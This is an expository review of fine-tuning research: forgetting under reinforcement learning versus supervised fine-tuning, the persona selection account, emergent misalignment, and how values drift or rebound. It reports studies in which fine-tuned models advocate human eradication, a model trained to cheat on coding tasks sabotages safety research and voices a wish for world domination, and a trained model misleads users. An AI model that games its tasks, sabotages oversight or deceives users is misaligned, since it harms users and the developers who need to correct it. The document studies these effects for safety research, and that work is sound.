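*RL's Razor* compared the two methods on real tasks by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For the language models, the reinforcement learning used GRPO without a penalty for moving away from the base model. GRPO compares the reward for each answer with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt.

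One study trained dozens of models at different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between the new task and six older benchmarks. With reinforcement learning, scores on the older benchmarks hardly changed as the new skill improved. With supervised fine-tuning, those scores fell, most steeply in mathematics.

A thorough search for the cause would take too much compute in large models, so the researchers used a small version of the problem. They trained a three-layer network to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits as odd or even, counting any digit of the same parity as a correct label. They then trained it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about the clothing. One supervised dataset labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. Reinforcement learning rewarded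 any label of the right parity.

Across about 500 networks and checkpoints per method, forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against KL divergence from the base network. This divergence was measured on the new task's inputs, so predicting forgetting required no data from the old task. A quadratic fit explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in these networks and 71% in the language models.

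This predictor weights the differences by the base model's probabilities, whereas the divergence in the three-answer example weights them by the new model's. Weighting by the new model's probabilities worked nearly as well in the small network, with an $R^2$ of 0.93. Changes in weights or activations were much worse predictors, with $R^2$ values between 0.34 and 0.58.

The researchers also examined an earlier claim that reinforcement learning changes only a small subset of a model's weights, which could have explained why it does less damage. They found that the updates looked sparse because of rounding, as the usual number format was too coarse to record many of the small changes. With a more precise format, the models performed identically and the updates were no longer sparse.

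### Which data, which algorithm

If distance from the base model causes forgetting, supervised fine-tuning should cause less of it when its labels stay close to what the network already does. For the digit task, the correct labelling nearest to the base network's own probabilities could be calculated, and supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training on labels from a network trained with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting. Both results suggest that the training data affect forgetting more than the algorithm does.

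A further experiment, on the chemistry questions, separated the effects of two features of reinforcement learning, training on the model's own answers and making wrong answers less likely. Training only on the model's own correct answers preserved old skills about as well as GRPO. A method that made wrong answers less likely but took all its examples from other sources caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning.

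Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Their supervised data were correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The drop in this table is the average loss of accuracy on other tasks, so a negative drop is a slight improvement:

| Model | New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop |
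|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | General knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

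These GRPO runs included a KL penalty, but removing it made little difference except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Models trained with a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, without GRPO's group comparison, usually learned less but forgot little. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) similarly reports that robot-control models trained on a series of tasks forgot little under reinforcement learning but a great deal under supervised fine-tuning.

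One result from Chen and colleagues fits poorly with the idea that the data distribution alone determines how much a model forgets. They also fine-tuned models on correct answers that the initial model had generated. By the proof in *RL's Razor*, those answers come from the nearest correct solution, so training on them should have caused very little forgetting. Yet training the 1-billion-parameter Llama model this way on general knowledge reduced its accuracy on other tasks by 34.6 points. Its divergence from the base model was 39.3, compared with 4.1 under GRPO.

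Training on safe data can evidently still cause forgetting. The model saw at most five sampled answers per prompt, so it may have learned those answers instead of the distribution they came from. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data removed most or all of the forgetting, so the model doesn't need to produce new answers at every step.

### Why correct examples can do harm

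Lambert (2026) explains the difference in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* through the two directions of KL divergence. Supervised fine-tuning minimises a divergence weighted by the target data, which penalises the model for giving too little probability to answers in the data. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises a divergence weighted by the model's own answers. One might expect supervised fine-tuning to preserve more of the model's old answers, since it spreads probability widely, and reinforcement learning to abandon them in favour of the best-rewarded ones.

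Chen and colleagues simulated reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning with simple bell curves. When the model was a single curve, the supervised objective preserved slightly more old knowledge. When the model had separate curves for old knowledge and the new task, reinforcement learning moved the new-task curve and barely changed the old one, while the supervised objective drew probability away from the old curve. Reinforcement learning's advantage shrank when the new target was very far from where the model started.

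Wording alone could also cause errors. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) splits each answer's score into a part shared by all answers with the same meaning and a part specific to its wording. A teacher who always answers correctly may still favour certain wordings. Supervised fine-tuning then ties the scores of those wordings to features the new prompts happen to share. Since the model outputs the highest-scoring answer, a favoured wording of one meaning can outscore the correct answer on prompts that need a different meaning.

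Liang and colleagues prove that supervised fine-tuning can cause errors on a task the model had mastered, if the teacher's preference among wordings is stronger for one meaning than for the other. Reinforcement learning from the same starting point causes no errors, because it rewards all correct wordings equally. The proof covers a linear model that starts with no preference among wordings, so it is unknown how much of the forgetting in language models comes from this effect.

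### A weaker correlation

KL divergence predicted forgetting much less well in Chen and colleagues' experiments than in *RL's Razor*. Across their models, methods and tasks, the correlation was only 0.52, so a straight line would explain 0.27 (0.52 squared) of the variation. That 0.27 is the fairer figure to compare with the 0.71 and 0.96 from *RL's Razor*, although those came from more flexible curves.

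GRPO had the smallest divergences and the least forgetting, but elsewhere larger divergences did not always come with more forgetting. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, training on its own correct answers to general-knowledge questions gave a divergence of 3.0 and a drop of 14.0 points. The same method with instruction-following data gave a divergence of 25.0 and a drop of only 3.0 points. Divergences were also far higher on the arithmetic puzzles, whatever the method.

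The same amount of divergence can therefore cause different amounts of forgetting on different tasks. This matters less when comparing training runs on a single task, as the digit experiment did, so KL divergence is a useful warning sign for a developer choosing between such runs. It is a poor way to predict whether training on law or on chemistry will cause more forgetting. Even within one task, more divergence sometimes came with less forgetting. On general knowledge, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model moved further from the base model when it imitated the larger model than when it imitated itself, but forgot less.

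### Does supervised fine-tuning have to forget?

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) repeated the worst case in the table above, Llama 3.1 8B on general knowledge. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, supervised fine-tuning matched GRPO's score on the new task with essentially no loss elsewhere. On tool use with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, gentler settings lowered the new-task score by 1.03 points but reduced the loss on older tasks by 9.27 points. Much of the reported forgetting thus came from choosing settings only by their score on the new task.

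Joshi and colleagues then compared supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation, an on-policy method that also learns from written examples. In self-distillation, the model generates an answer, and a slowly updated copy of the model, which is given the example, supplies target probabilities for each word. They chose the settings for both methods based on the sum of the gain on the new task and the change on nine groups of older skills.

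On chemistry, supervised fine-tuning gained 34.6 points on the new task and lost 1.4 on old skills, while self-distillation gained 37.0 and lost 3.2. The methods were also close on tool use. On bar-exam questions, however, supervised fine-tuning gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9, while self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. Self-distillation also kept old skills over a wider range of learning rates. Most of the losses were on tests that required the model to write something, such as code. Multiple-choice scores were fairly stable, so some of the lost knowledge may still have been in the model.

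*RL's Razor* also compared each method at its best settings, so the studies disagree about how well supervised fine-tuning can do. Joshi and colleagues did not run the same tuning for reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. At common settings, on-policy training clearly does less damage to unrelated skills, but no one has shown that supervised fine-tuning must do more damage when developers tune it to preserve those skills.

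During reinforcement learning, a model also forgets parts of the task it is training on. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) tracked the success rate on each problem and defined unrecovered loss as the average gap between the best rate so far and the current one. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on competition mathematics gained 28.2 points when each problem is counted at its best, but it had lost 17.5 of those points by the end of training. Replaying the model's earlier correct solutions cut the unrecovered loss to 4.5 points and raised final accuracy from 34.4% to 41.3%. A KL penalty did not reliably prevent this forgetting.

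During the reinforcement runs, the answers that the model trained on changed even though the problems stayed the same. To isolate the effect of this change, Shen and colleagues collected successful answers from the runs and used them for supervised fine-tuning, once in their original order and once shuffled. The original order caused more unrecovered loss than the shuffled order in all six comparisons, and in five of them it also left the model less likely to solve a problem within 64 attempts. This fits the example of "4" crowding out "four". On-policy training tends to protect abilities outside the task while narrowing the range of solutions within it.

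### Less change inside, but not clearly the same circuits

If reinforcement learning keeps more old abilities than supervised fine-tuning, it might do so by reusing old circuits. Internal measurements also show that it changes the model less. *RL's Razor* compared how base and fine-tuned models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs, using a score that is 1 when the paragraphs have the same relationships to one another in both models. Models with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning.

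In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning to train separate models from the same base on the same mathematics data. The two versions of Qwen2.5-7B scored almost the same on a mathematics test (71.4% after reinforcement learning and 69.2% after supervised fine-tuning). On commonsense questions, the base model scored 77.6%, compared with 76.1% after reinforcement learning and 30.1% after supervised fine-tuning.

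They then used crosscoders to compare each model's features with the base model's. Most were shared in both cases, but supervised fine-tuning produced many features that seemed new and left many old ones without a counterpart. Reinforcement learning produced few of either kind. These crosscoders used the length penalty that can make a strengthened old feature look new, so the counts are better evidence of how much each method changed the model than of how many features it created.

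Shi and colleagues also found 50 features in one model and 16 in another that were more active after reinforcement learning across five tasks. Switching these features off in the RL-trained models made some correct answers wrong, and amplifying them in the base models made some wrong answers correct. This suggests that the base models already had machinery these features could control. But the tests used only questions that the base model had answered incorrectly and the RL-trained model had answered correctly, so any change in correctness could only go in the expected direction.

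*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct circuit comparison. They trained an on-off mask over the attention heads of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to find those that affected its answers to science questions. The original model's circuit had 297 of its 576 heads. About 68% of these were also in the circuit after reinforcement learning, compared with 52% after supervised fine-tuning.

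The circuits are so large that much of this overlap would occur by chance. A random selection of heads as large as the reinforced model's circuit, about 296 heads, would include 51% of the base circuit. A selection as large as the supervised model's circuit, 265 heads, would include 46%. Reinforcement learning kept about 17 points more of the base circuit than chance, while supervised fine-tuning kept only about 6 points more. The study reports no repeat searches on an unchanged model, so it is unclear how much of this difference could come from variation between searches.

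The study's design also makes the difference hard to interpret. Rojas Nunez and colleagues examined only the attention heads of one model, not its MLP blocks. They produced the reinforced model by training the supervised one further, so they compared supervised fine-tuning with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. If the figures are right, reinforcement learning restored heads that supervised fine-tuning had removed from the circuit, which is different from leaving them undisturbed. They also searched only for the circuit that answers science questions, the new task, and not for the circuits behind the older skills, which forgetting would damage.

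The reinforced model kept more of its old abilities despite having the larger KL divergence from the base model. This conflicts only indirectly with the account based on distance, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured divergence on the older benchmarks, whereas *RL's Razor* measured it on the new task. A model can change how it words its answers to old questions without getting more of them wrong. Still, if outputs can move further from the base model's while more of a circuit stays in place, KL divergence can't replace a measurement of the circuit itself.

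## Whether training selects values a model already represents

Most of the evidence so far concerns skills, which researchers can test by marking answers right or wrong. Values are harder to trace, but the same question applies to them. Training a model to be honest, or accidentally training it to be harmful, could create a new disposition or strengthen one that the model learned in pretraining, from text by and about honest and harmful people.

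### The Assistant as a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that training mainly strengthens values a model already represents. To predict text well, a base model has to predict what many kinds of people and fictional characters would say next, so it learns to simulate these characters, called personas. Post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining, then refines one persona, the Assistant, which answers users. The Assistant's traits largely determine how the finished system behaves.

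If so, training on a response should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. In the strictest version of this idea, training works like updating on evidence. For a character $c$, a prompt $x$ and a response $y$,

$$P(c\mid x,y)\propto P(y\mid x,c)\,P(c)$$

Suppose the model starts with a 1% probability that the Assistant is malicious and a 99% probability that it is competent and kind. A malicious programmer would write insecure code half the time, and a competent, kind one 1% of the time. One insecure example raises the probability of malice to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. A character that the model couldn't simulate would start with a probability of zero, and no number of examples would raise it. Marks and colleagues think this version is somewhat too strong, but it shows why a few unusual examples might change a model's behaviour on many subjects.

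They also expect gradient descent to favour reuse, because a base model can already simulate agents with many different goals, and adapting one of these is a simpler way to fit the training data than building a new agent. They support this by analogy with evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for different purposes. The finding that strong existing features learn fastest in small networks is better evidence, although none of those networks had anything like a character.

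Some evidence comes from odd behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" when asked why humans crave sugar. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's answer with words about hiding a secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded that goal.

Comparing a model's internals before and after post-training is more informative. Dictionaries of features learned from a base model usually work on its post-trained version, and Minder and colleagues, using crosscoders, found that under 1% of features were specific to the chat model. One direction in activation space tracks how strongly a model behaves as the Assistant. The same direction exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful human characters. Marks and colleagues warn that reused features may be easier to interpret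 than new ones, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked at when such directions form. At 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, they compared the model's activations when it wrote about a character with a trait, such as cruelty, with its activations when it wrote about a character without it. The difference gave a direction for the trait. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and adding them to the post-trained model's activations still made it express the traits. The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, so pretraining kept refining them. Humour, however, had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

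A model can represent a trait without acting on it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes models whose pretraining included text meant to give the Assistant good values. At the end of pretraining, these models scored 52.1% on a test of those values and ordinary models scored 49.3%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Most of the gap appeared only after post-training. Post-training therefore still has to select the character, even when pretraining has supplied it.

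### Behaviour that no character explains

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its persona explains. Suppose a base model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switched, it would mislead users even though neither character is dishonest, so checking the characters' values would not reveal the problem.

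A coin-toss test also shows that post-training affects more than the Assistant's own replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a user's message in which a coin decided the model's next task. When heads led to a task the model preferred, it gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Across many variants, its base model gave the two outcomes nearly equal probabilities. The Assistant's preferences may have spread to other characters, or post-training may have created preferences that belong to no character.

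The other doubt is whether the account will still hold as post-training gets longer. Networks that start from random weights can learn superhuman chess by reinforcement learning alone, with no human characters to draw on, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't need a persona. A model that learns more after pretraining has more room to develop such behaviour without one. Marks and colleagues had not noticed the account becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they describe this as an impression and offer no measurement.

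### Insecure code and unrelated harm

A surprising result from 2025 is a harder test of the account. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and even advocated human eradication. This is emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful data makes a model behave badly across unrelated settings. Training on bad medical or financial advice can also cause it.

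*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither of the controls, secure code and insecure code presented as educational, had the same effect. The persona selection model explains this, since writing flawed code for a class is not evidence of malice. *The persona selection model*, Anthropic's short summary of the theory, describes a similar case in which training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. Explicitly asking for the cheating during training prevented this.

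However, these explanations came after the fact. Experts surveyed before the first results came out failed to predict emergent misalignment. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the theory doesn't predict how coherent the resulting character will be.

### Why the general solution wins

A model trained on bad medical advice usually becomes broadly misaligned instead of learning to give bad advice only about medicine. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. They first needed a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, which was difficult to train. Adding good advice from other fields to the training data didn't work. The model still became broadly misaligned when a sixth of the data was bad medical advice, and with much less than that it hardly learned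 to give bad medical advice.

They succeeded by adding a KL divergence penalty. While the model trained on bad medical advice, the penalty kept its output probabilities on questions from other fields close to those of the original chat model.

| Training | Bad advice on medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice alone | about 60% | about 40% |
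| One part bad medical advice to twelve parts good advice from other fields | under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with the KL penalty | up to 65% | 0% |

The model can therefore represent a narrow solution. When the penalty was too weak, however, the model only appeared to have learned it. It gave no misaligned answers to general questions at first, but began to give them when the researchers scaled up the changes that fine-tuning had made. It had learned the general solution, but at a strength just too low to affect its behaviour.

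Soligo and colleagues then compared narrow and general solutions of three sizes, from a single vector added to one layer's activations to a larger LoRA adapter. To measure efficiency, they rescaled each solution's learned weights to a range of sizes and recorded the loss on the bad medical advice. The narrow solutions typically needed larger weights to reach their lowest loss, which was still higher than that of the general solutions. Efficiency has much the same meaning in the explanation of grokking.

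To measure stability, they mixed noise into the learned weights $x$:

$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y$$

Here $y$ is noise at right angles to $x$, and $\varepsilon$ sets the amount of noise. At $\varepsilon = 0.6$, the result is $0.8x + 0.6y$. Loss rose faster for the narrow solution at every noise level, whatever the size of the adapter.

The last test was to remove the penalty from a model that had already learned the narrow solution and continue training on the same medical data. Both the single vector and the LoRA adapters went back to the general solution. This answers the objection to the efficiency results that any solution found under an extra constraint is likely to fit the training data less well. Without the constraint, the gradient still led away from the narrow solution, even though the model already gave bad medical advice.

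Being harmful about everything improves a model's score on medicine. One unconfirmed explanation is that a narrow model has to distinguish medical questions from others, and the loss heavily penalizes rare mistakes. Suppose a general model always gives the target answer a probability of 0.90, for an average loss of 0.11. A narrow model gives the target 0.95 on 95% of the examples, but only 0.01 on the other 5% because it doesn't reliably identify topics such as jaw pain as medical. Its average probability is slightly higher, at 0.903, but its average loss is 0.28.

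Changing the learning-rate schedule didn't lead to a narrow solution either. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several schedules for training on risky financial advice. On their larger sets of questions, when one run fit the training data better than another, its alignment score was at most about 5 points higher out of 100.

The general solution resembles the small wrappers that fine-tuning put around old skills, because it changes something the model already represents. The narrow solution also needs a condition that restricts the change to medicine. Soligo and colleagues also found that the general direction had more influence on the kind of text used in pretraining. Their results don't explain why pretraining links bad medical advice to world domination.

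### The features behind the change

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) looked for this link in four open models. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a dictionary of features as crosscoders do, but for one model at a time. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules), and weakened features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity.

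Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved model was sometimes enough to make it misaligned. In the strongest case, 62% of answers became misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning in any of the models. Only a fifth of the chosen features worked, but features picked at random almost never did. The models evidently contained features that could produce the behaviour before any harmful fine-tuning. These features produced different kinds of misalignment rather than a single evil character. In Gemma 2, one feature led to fantasies of being worshipped, another to rigid rules about gender, and a third to political rallying cries.

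The web pages that most activated these features were often about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on such pages did not reliably misalign a model, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs generated from the same material did. The persona selection model could explain this, since a story about a villain is little evidence of how the Assistant behaves. Vetter and colleagues suggest that either the answer format or the machine-written style caused the difference.

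Separate fine-tunes also seem to change behaviour through some of the same components. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three copies of a small Qwen model on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. For each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far the head's output moved the original model towards a harmful direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies, which would almost never happen by chance. They then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model:

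| Training data | Misaligned answers | With the top five heads' outputs replaced | With random heads' outputs replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

If each copy had built its own harmful circuits, they would be unlikely to be in the same heads. The structure of the original model probably shaped all three. But the final test used only nine prompts, and the example answers that defined the harmful direction all came from the medical copy, which may have made the copies look more alike than they are.

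### Spread without a character

Harm could also spread because feature directions overlap under superposition. If training shifts activations by an amount $s$ along feature $a$, later layers that read feature $b$ see a change of

$$s\,(\phi_a\cdot\phi_b)$$

where both directions have length 1. With a cosine of 0.3, a shift of 2 along a feature for risky advice would add 0.6 to a neighbouring feature for cruelty, even if no training example was cruel. Minegishi and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation of this kind. As Vetter and colleagues summarise it, data whose features lie close to toxic features is more likely to cause emergent misalignment.

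If training selects a persona, the training data is evidence about who is speaking, and the change should spread to whatever that character would do. If overlap between features is the cause, the change should spread to nearby features whether or not one character would have them all. The educational control favours persona selection, because the code was still insecure and only its apparent purpose had changed. Overlap could explain the result only if the new purpose activated different features.

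Other results fit the overlap explanation better. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured how far each test question was from the average of the training data in the base model's representations. Questions closer to the training data got worse answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Asking a model to play an evil character produced a different pattern.

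Zhang and colleagues also used a model's activations on each question before harmful fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. The predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions, whether the activations came from the pretrained model or its instruction-tuned version. The activations may reflect that some questions are more likely than others to elicit harmful answers, so this result doesn't show how the harm spreads.

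They also found that the more a question's activations overlapped with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning, the more similarly both sets of activations shifted during it. In a middle layer, a fitted curve explained 84% of the variation in this similarity, compared with 3% when they measured overlap with random directions instead. In the last layer, it explained only 26%. Shifts in activations don't always change behaviour.

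The overlap and persona selection explanations aren't mutually exclusive, because a persona might itself consist of many neighbouring features. Both also imply that harmful training mostly amplifies what the model already learned in pretraining.

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) suggest that harmful training also damages the mechanisms that keep characters distinct. They had models answer a moral questionnaire, on a scale from 0 to 5, in the roles of 100 people. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after insecure code. The original models scored low on care and fairness when playing toxic characters, but the models trained on insecure code still scored high on both, so they hadn't simply adopted one of those characters. Their answers in a given role also became less consistent,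 although training on secure code produced much of the same effect. If Costa and Vicente are right, emergent misalignment comes partly from changes to existing mechanisms, so selection alone can't explain it.

Studies also disagree about whether different harmful fine-tunes converge on the same direction. Soligo and colleagues found that they do, while *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* reports no general direction that transfers between them. Domingues and colleagues point out that each explanation rests on different data, models and training, so nobody can yet test one against another. In their own comparison of eight models and thirteen datasets, models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment differed greatly in what they did wrong, such as deceiving users or flattering them. A single villainous persona shared by all the models would not produce such varied results, though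 different data could select different personas.

### Blocking the usual features

If harmful training works by turning up existing features, holding those features down should prevent the harm. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (*BLOCK-EM*, 2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. They found 20 features in one layer that could produce misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one. They then fine-tuned the original model on bad financial advice, with a penalty whenever one of these features moved further in the harmful direction than in the original.

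After one pass through the data with ordinary fine-tuning, 40% of answers outside finance were misaligned. A moderate penalty cut this to 21%. A very strong one cut it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers then made little sense. The models still learned to give bad financial advice. Penalising the same 20 features also reduced misalignment from other kinds of harmful data, by an average of 93% across six fields at one setting. Penalising random features had much less effect, if any.

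With more passes through the data, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. To test whether later layers had learned to work around the restriction, Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze those layers, but misalignment still came back. When they replaced the restricted layer's activations with the original model's, misalignment disappeared. The harmful signal was therefore present in that layer, carried by something other than the 20 penalised features. They searched the layer again and found more features that could steer the model towards misalignment. Penalising both sets kept misalignment lower for longer.

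This suggests that gradient descent reuses the usual features first but doesn't require them. With enough further training, it can find another route when a penalty discourages their use. The result is weaker evidence that training can build a harmful disposition from scratch. The search selects features partly by whether strengthening them in the original model produces misalignment, so the substitute features were probably already in that model too.

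## How well values survive later training

Harmful fine-tuning mostly strengthens features a model already has. Developers also face the opposite problem when a model has the values they want and they then train it on something unrelated.

In the earlier example of an honest model that learns to write code, honesty should persist if training leaves the circuits behind it unchanged. If training modifies those circuits, honesty should drift on every subject, and measurements inside the model should show changes in the underlying features. If coding comes to rely on other parts of the model, honesty should hold in conversation but may fail during coding. These predictions are inferences from skills such as arithmetic. Behaviour alone can't fully test them, because a model can give the same answers whether a value is damaged or is intact but no longer controls the output.

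### Where a model's stances come from

A single answer is a poor guide to a model's values. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave two leading models a test that asks for the most fitting emoji. Across five runs, the models answered over half of the items inconsistently, even at a setting meant to limit randomness.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, sampled five answers to each of 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. If $v_t(s)$ is the average probability of stance $s$ at checkpoint $t$, the drift magnitude between two checkpoints is

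$$M_s(t,t') = v_{t'}(s) - v_t(s)$$

Drift time is the fraction of training that passes before a stance comes close to its highest or lowest level.

The researchers fine-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, or Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions. On WildChat, the smallest Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points within the first 9% of training. On Alpaca, its probability of a neutral answer rose by 1 point and that of a supportive answer by 15. The stances came from the data, since about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

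Preference training came next. It uses pairs of answers, one of which people or another model preferred. PPO trains a reward model on these pairs and then applies reinforcement learning with a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. DPO skips the reward model and directly makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones, using the starting model as a reference. SimPO does the same without the reference. With a widely used preference dataset, the probability of a neutral answer fell by these amounts:

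| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 5 points | 13 points | 10 points |
| Immigration | 10 points | 12 points | 17 points |
| Climate change | 18 points | 10 points | 24 points |

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning largely sets a model's values and that preference training rarely changes them. "Rarely" seems fair for abortion, but a fall of 24 points is not small compared with the earlier rise of 38 points.

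The researchers suspected that stances moved so little because the preferred and rejected answers differed mainly in style. To test this, they built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When they marked the supportive answers as preferred, DPO raised the small Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15. When they marked the opposing answers as preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition. PPO changed support by at most 2 points in either direction, but the model drifted more when the researchers weakened the KL penalty.

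A stance tends to last when later data don't contradict it and the training method keeps the model near its starting point. Similarly, features in image networks survive a second task that uses them in the same way. But the later training in this study was on preferences, not a new skill, and the study measured only what the models wrote.

### The pull of pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) are more pessimistic. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, they argue that language models are elastic, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. Resistance, in their terms, is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour while developers try to change it. Rebound is an aligned model's tendency to return to that behaviour, and to do so faster the more alignment training had changed it.

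Their argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text. If the model gives the next word a probability of $p$, an ideal code needs $-\log_2 p$ bits to record that word, so a word with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a word with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Lowering the training loss is therefore the same as shortening the code. A model of limited size can't compress everything equally well, and it saves the most bits by compressing its largest dataset best.

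Suppose a model compresses a large pretraining set $D_1$, a much smaller alignment set $D_2$ and a still smaller set of new data $D_3$. As $D_3$ grows, compression of both older sets gets worse, and Ji and colleagues derive that

$$\frac{\text{rate of worsening on } D_2}{\text{rate of worsening on } D_1} \sim \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

If a model has 10,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, later training should worsen its performance on the alignment data roughly 10,000 times as fast as its performance on the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end. When the pair is pulled, the softer spring, which represents the smaller dataset, stretches further.

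The proof does not closely match real fine-tuning. It assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which the paper names as its main theoretical limitation. It also assumes the model compresses all three datasets together, so it leaves out the order of training and the learning rate, both of which greatly affected forgetting in the experiments on skills.

To test resistance, the researchers saved three checkpoints during one round of supervised fine-tuning. They then trained earlier checkpoints on answers from later ones, and later checkpoints on answers from earlier ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets, by margins of 0.0002 to 0.096. However, the result could also mean that answers from earlier checkpoints are easier to imitate.

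The rebound test is more convincing. The researchers trained two models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, then on a smaller number of negative ones. Models with more positive training started out more positive, but their positivity fell faster and ended up lower. The decline then levelled off, as expected if the models were approaching their pretrained behaviour. The researchers found the same pattern with safe and unsafe conversations, and rebound was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

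Larger models also forget less of their pretraining when they learn something new. The two findings are compatible, because a model that retains more of its pretrained behaviour may lose later changes more easily. Longer pretraining can also make a model's loss sharper and the model easier to disturb, which is another possible explanation for its effect.

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmless fine-tuning data push models back towards their pretrained state. They fine-tuned two chat models on 3,000 general instructions, chosen either at random or for their medium-sized gradients, and measured each fine-tuned model's KL divergence from the pretrained model and from the original chat model.

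| Model | Examples | Divergence from pretrained model | Divergence from chat model | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12.7% |
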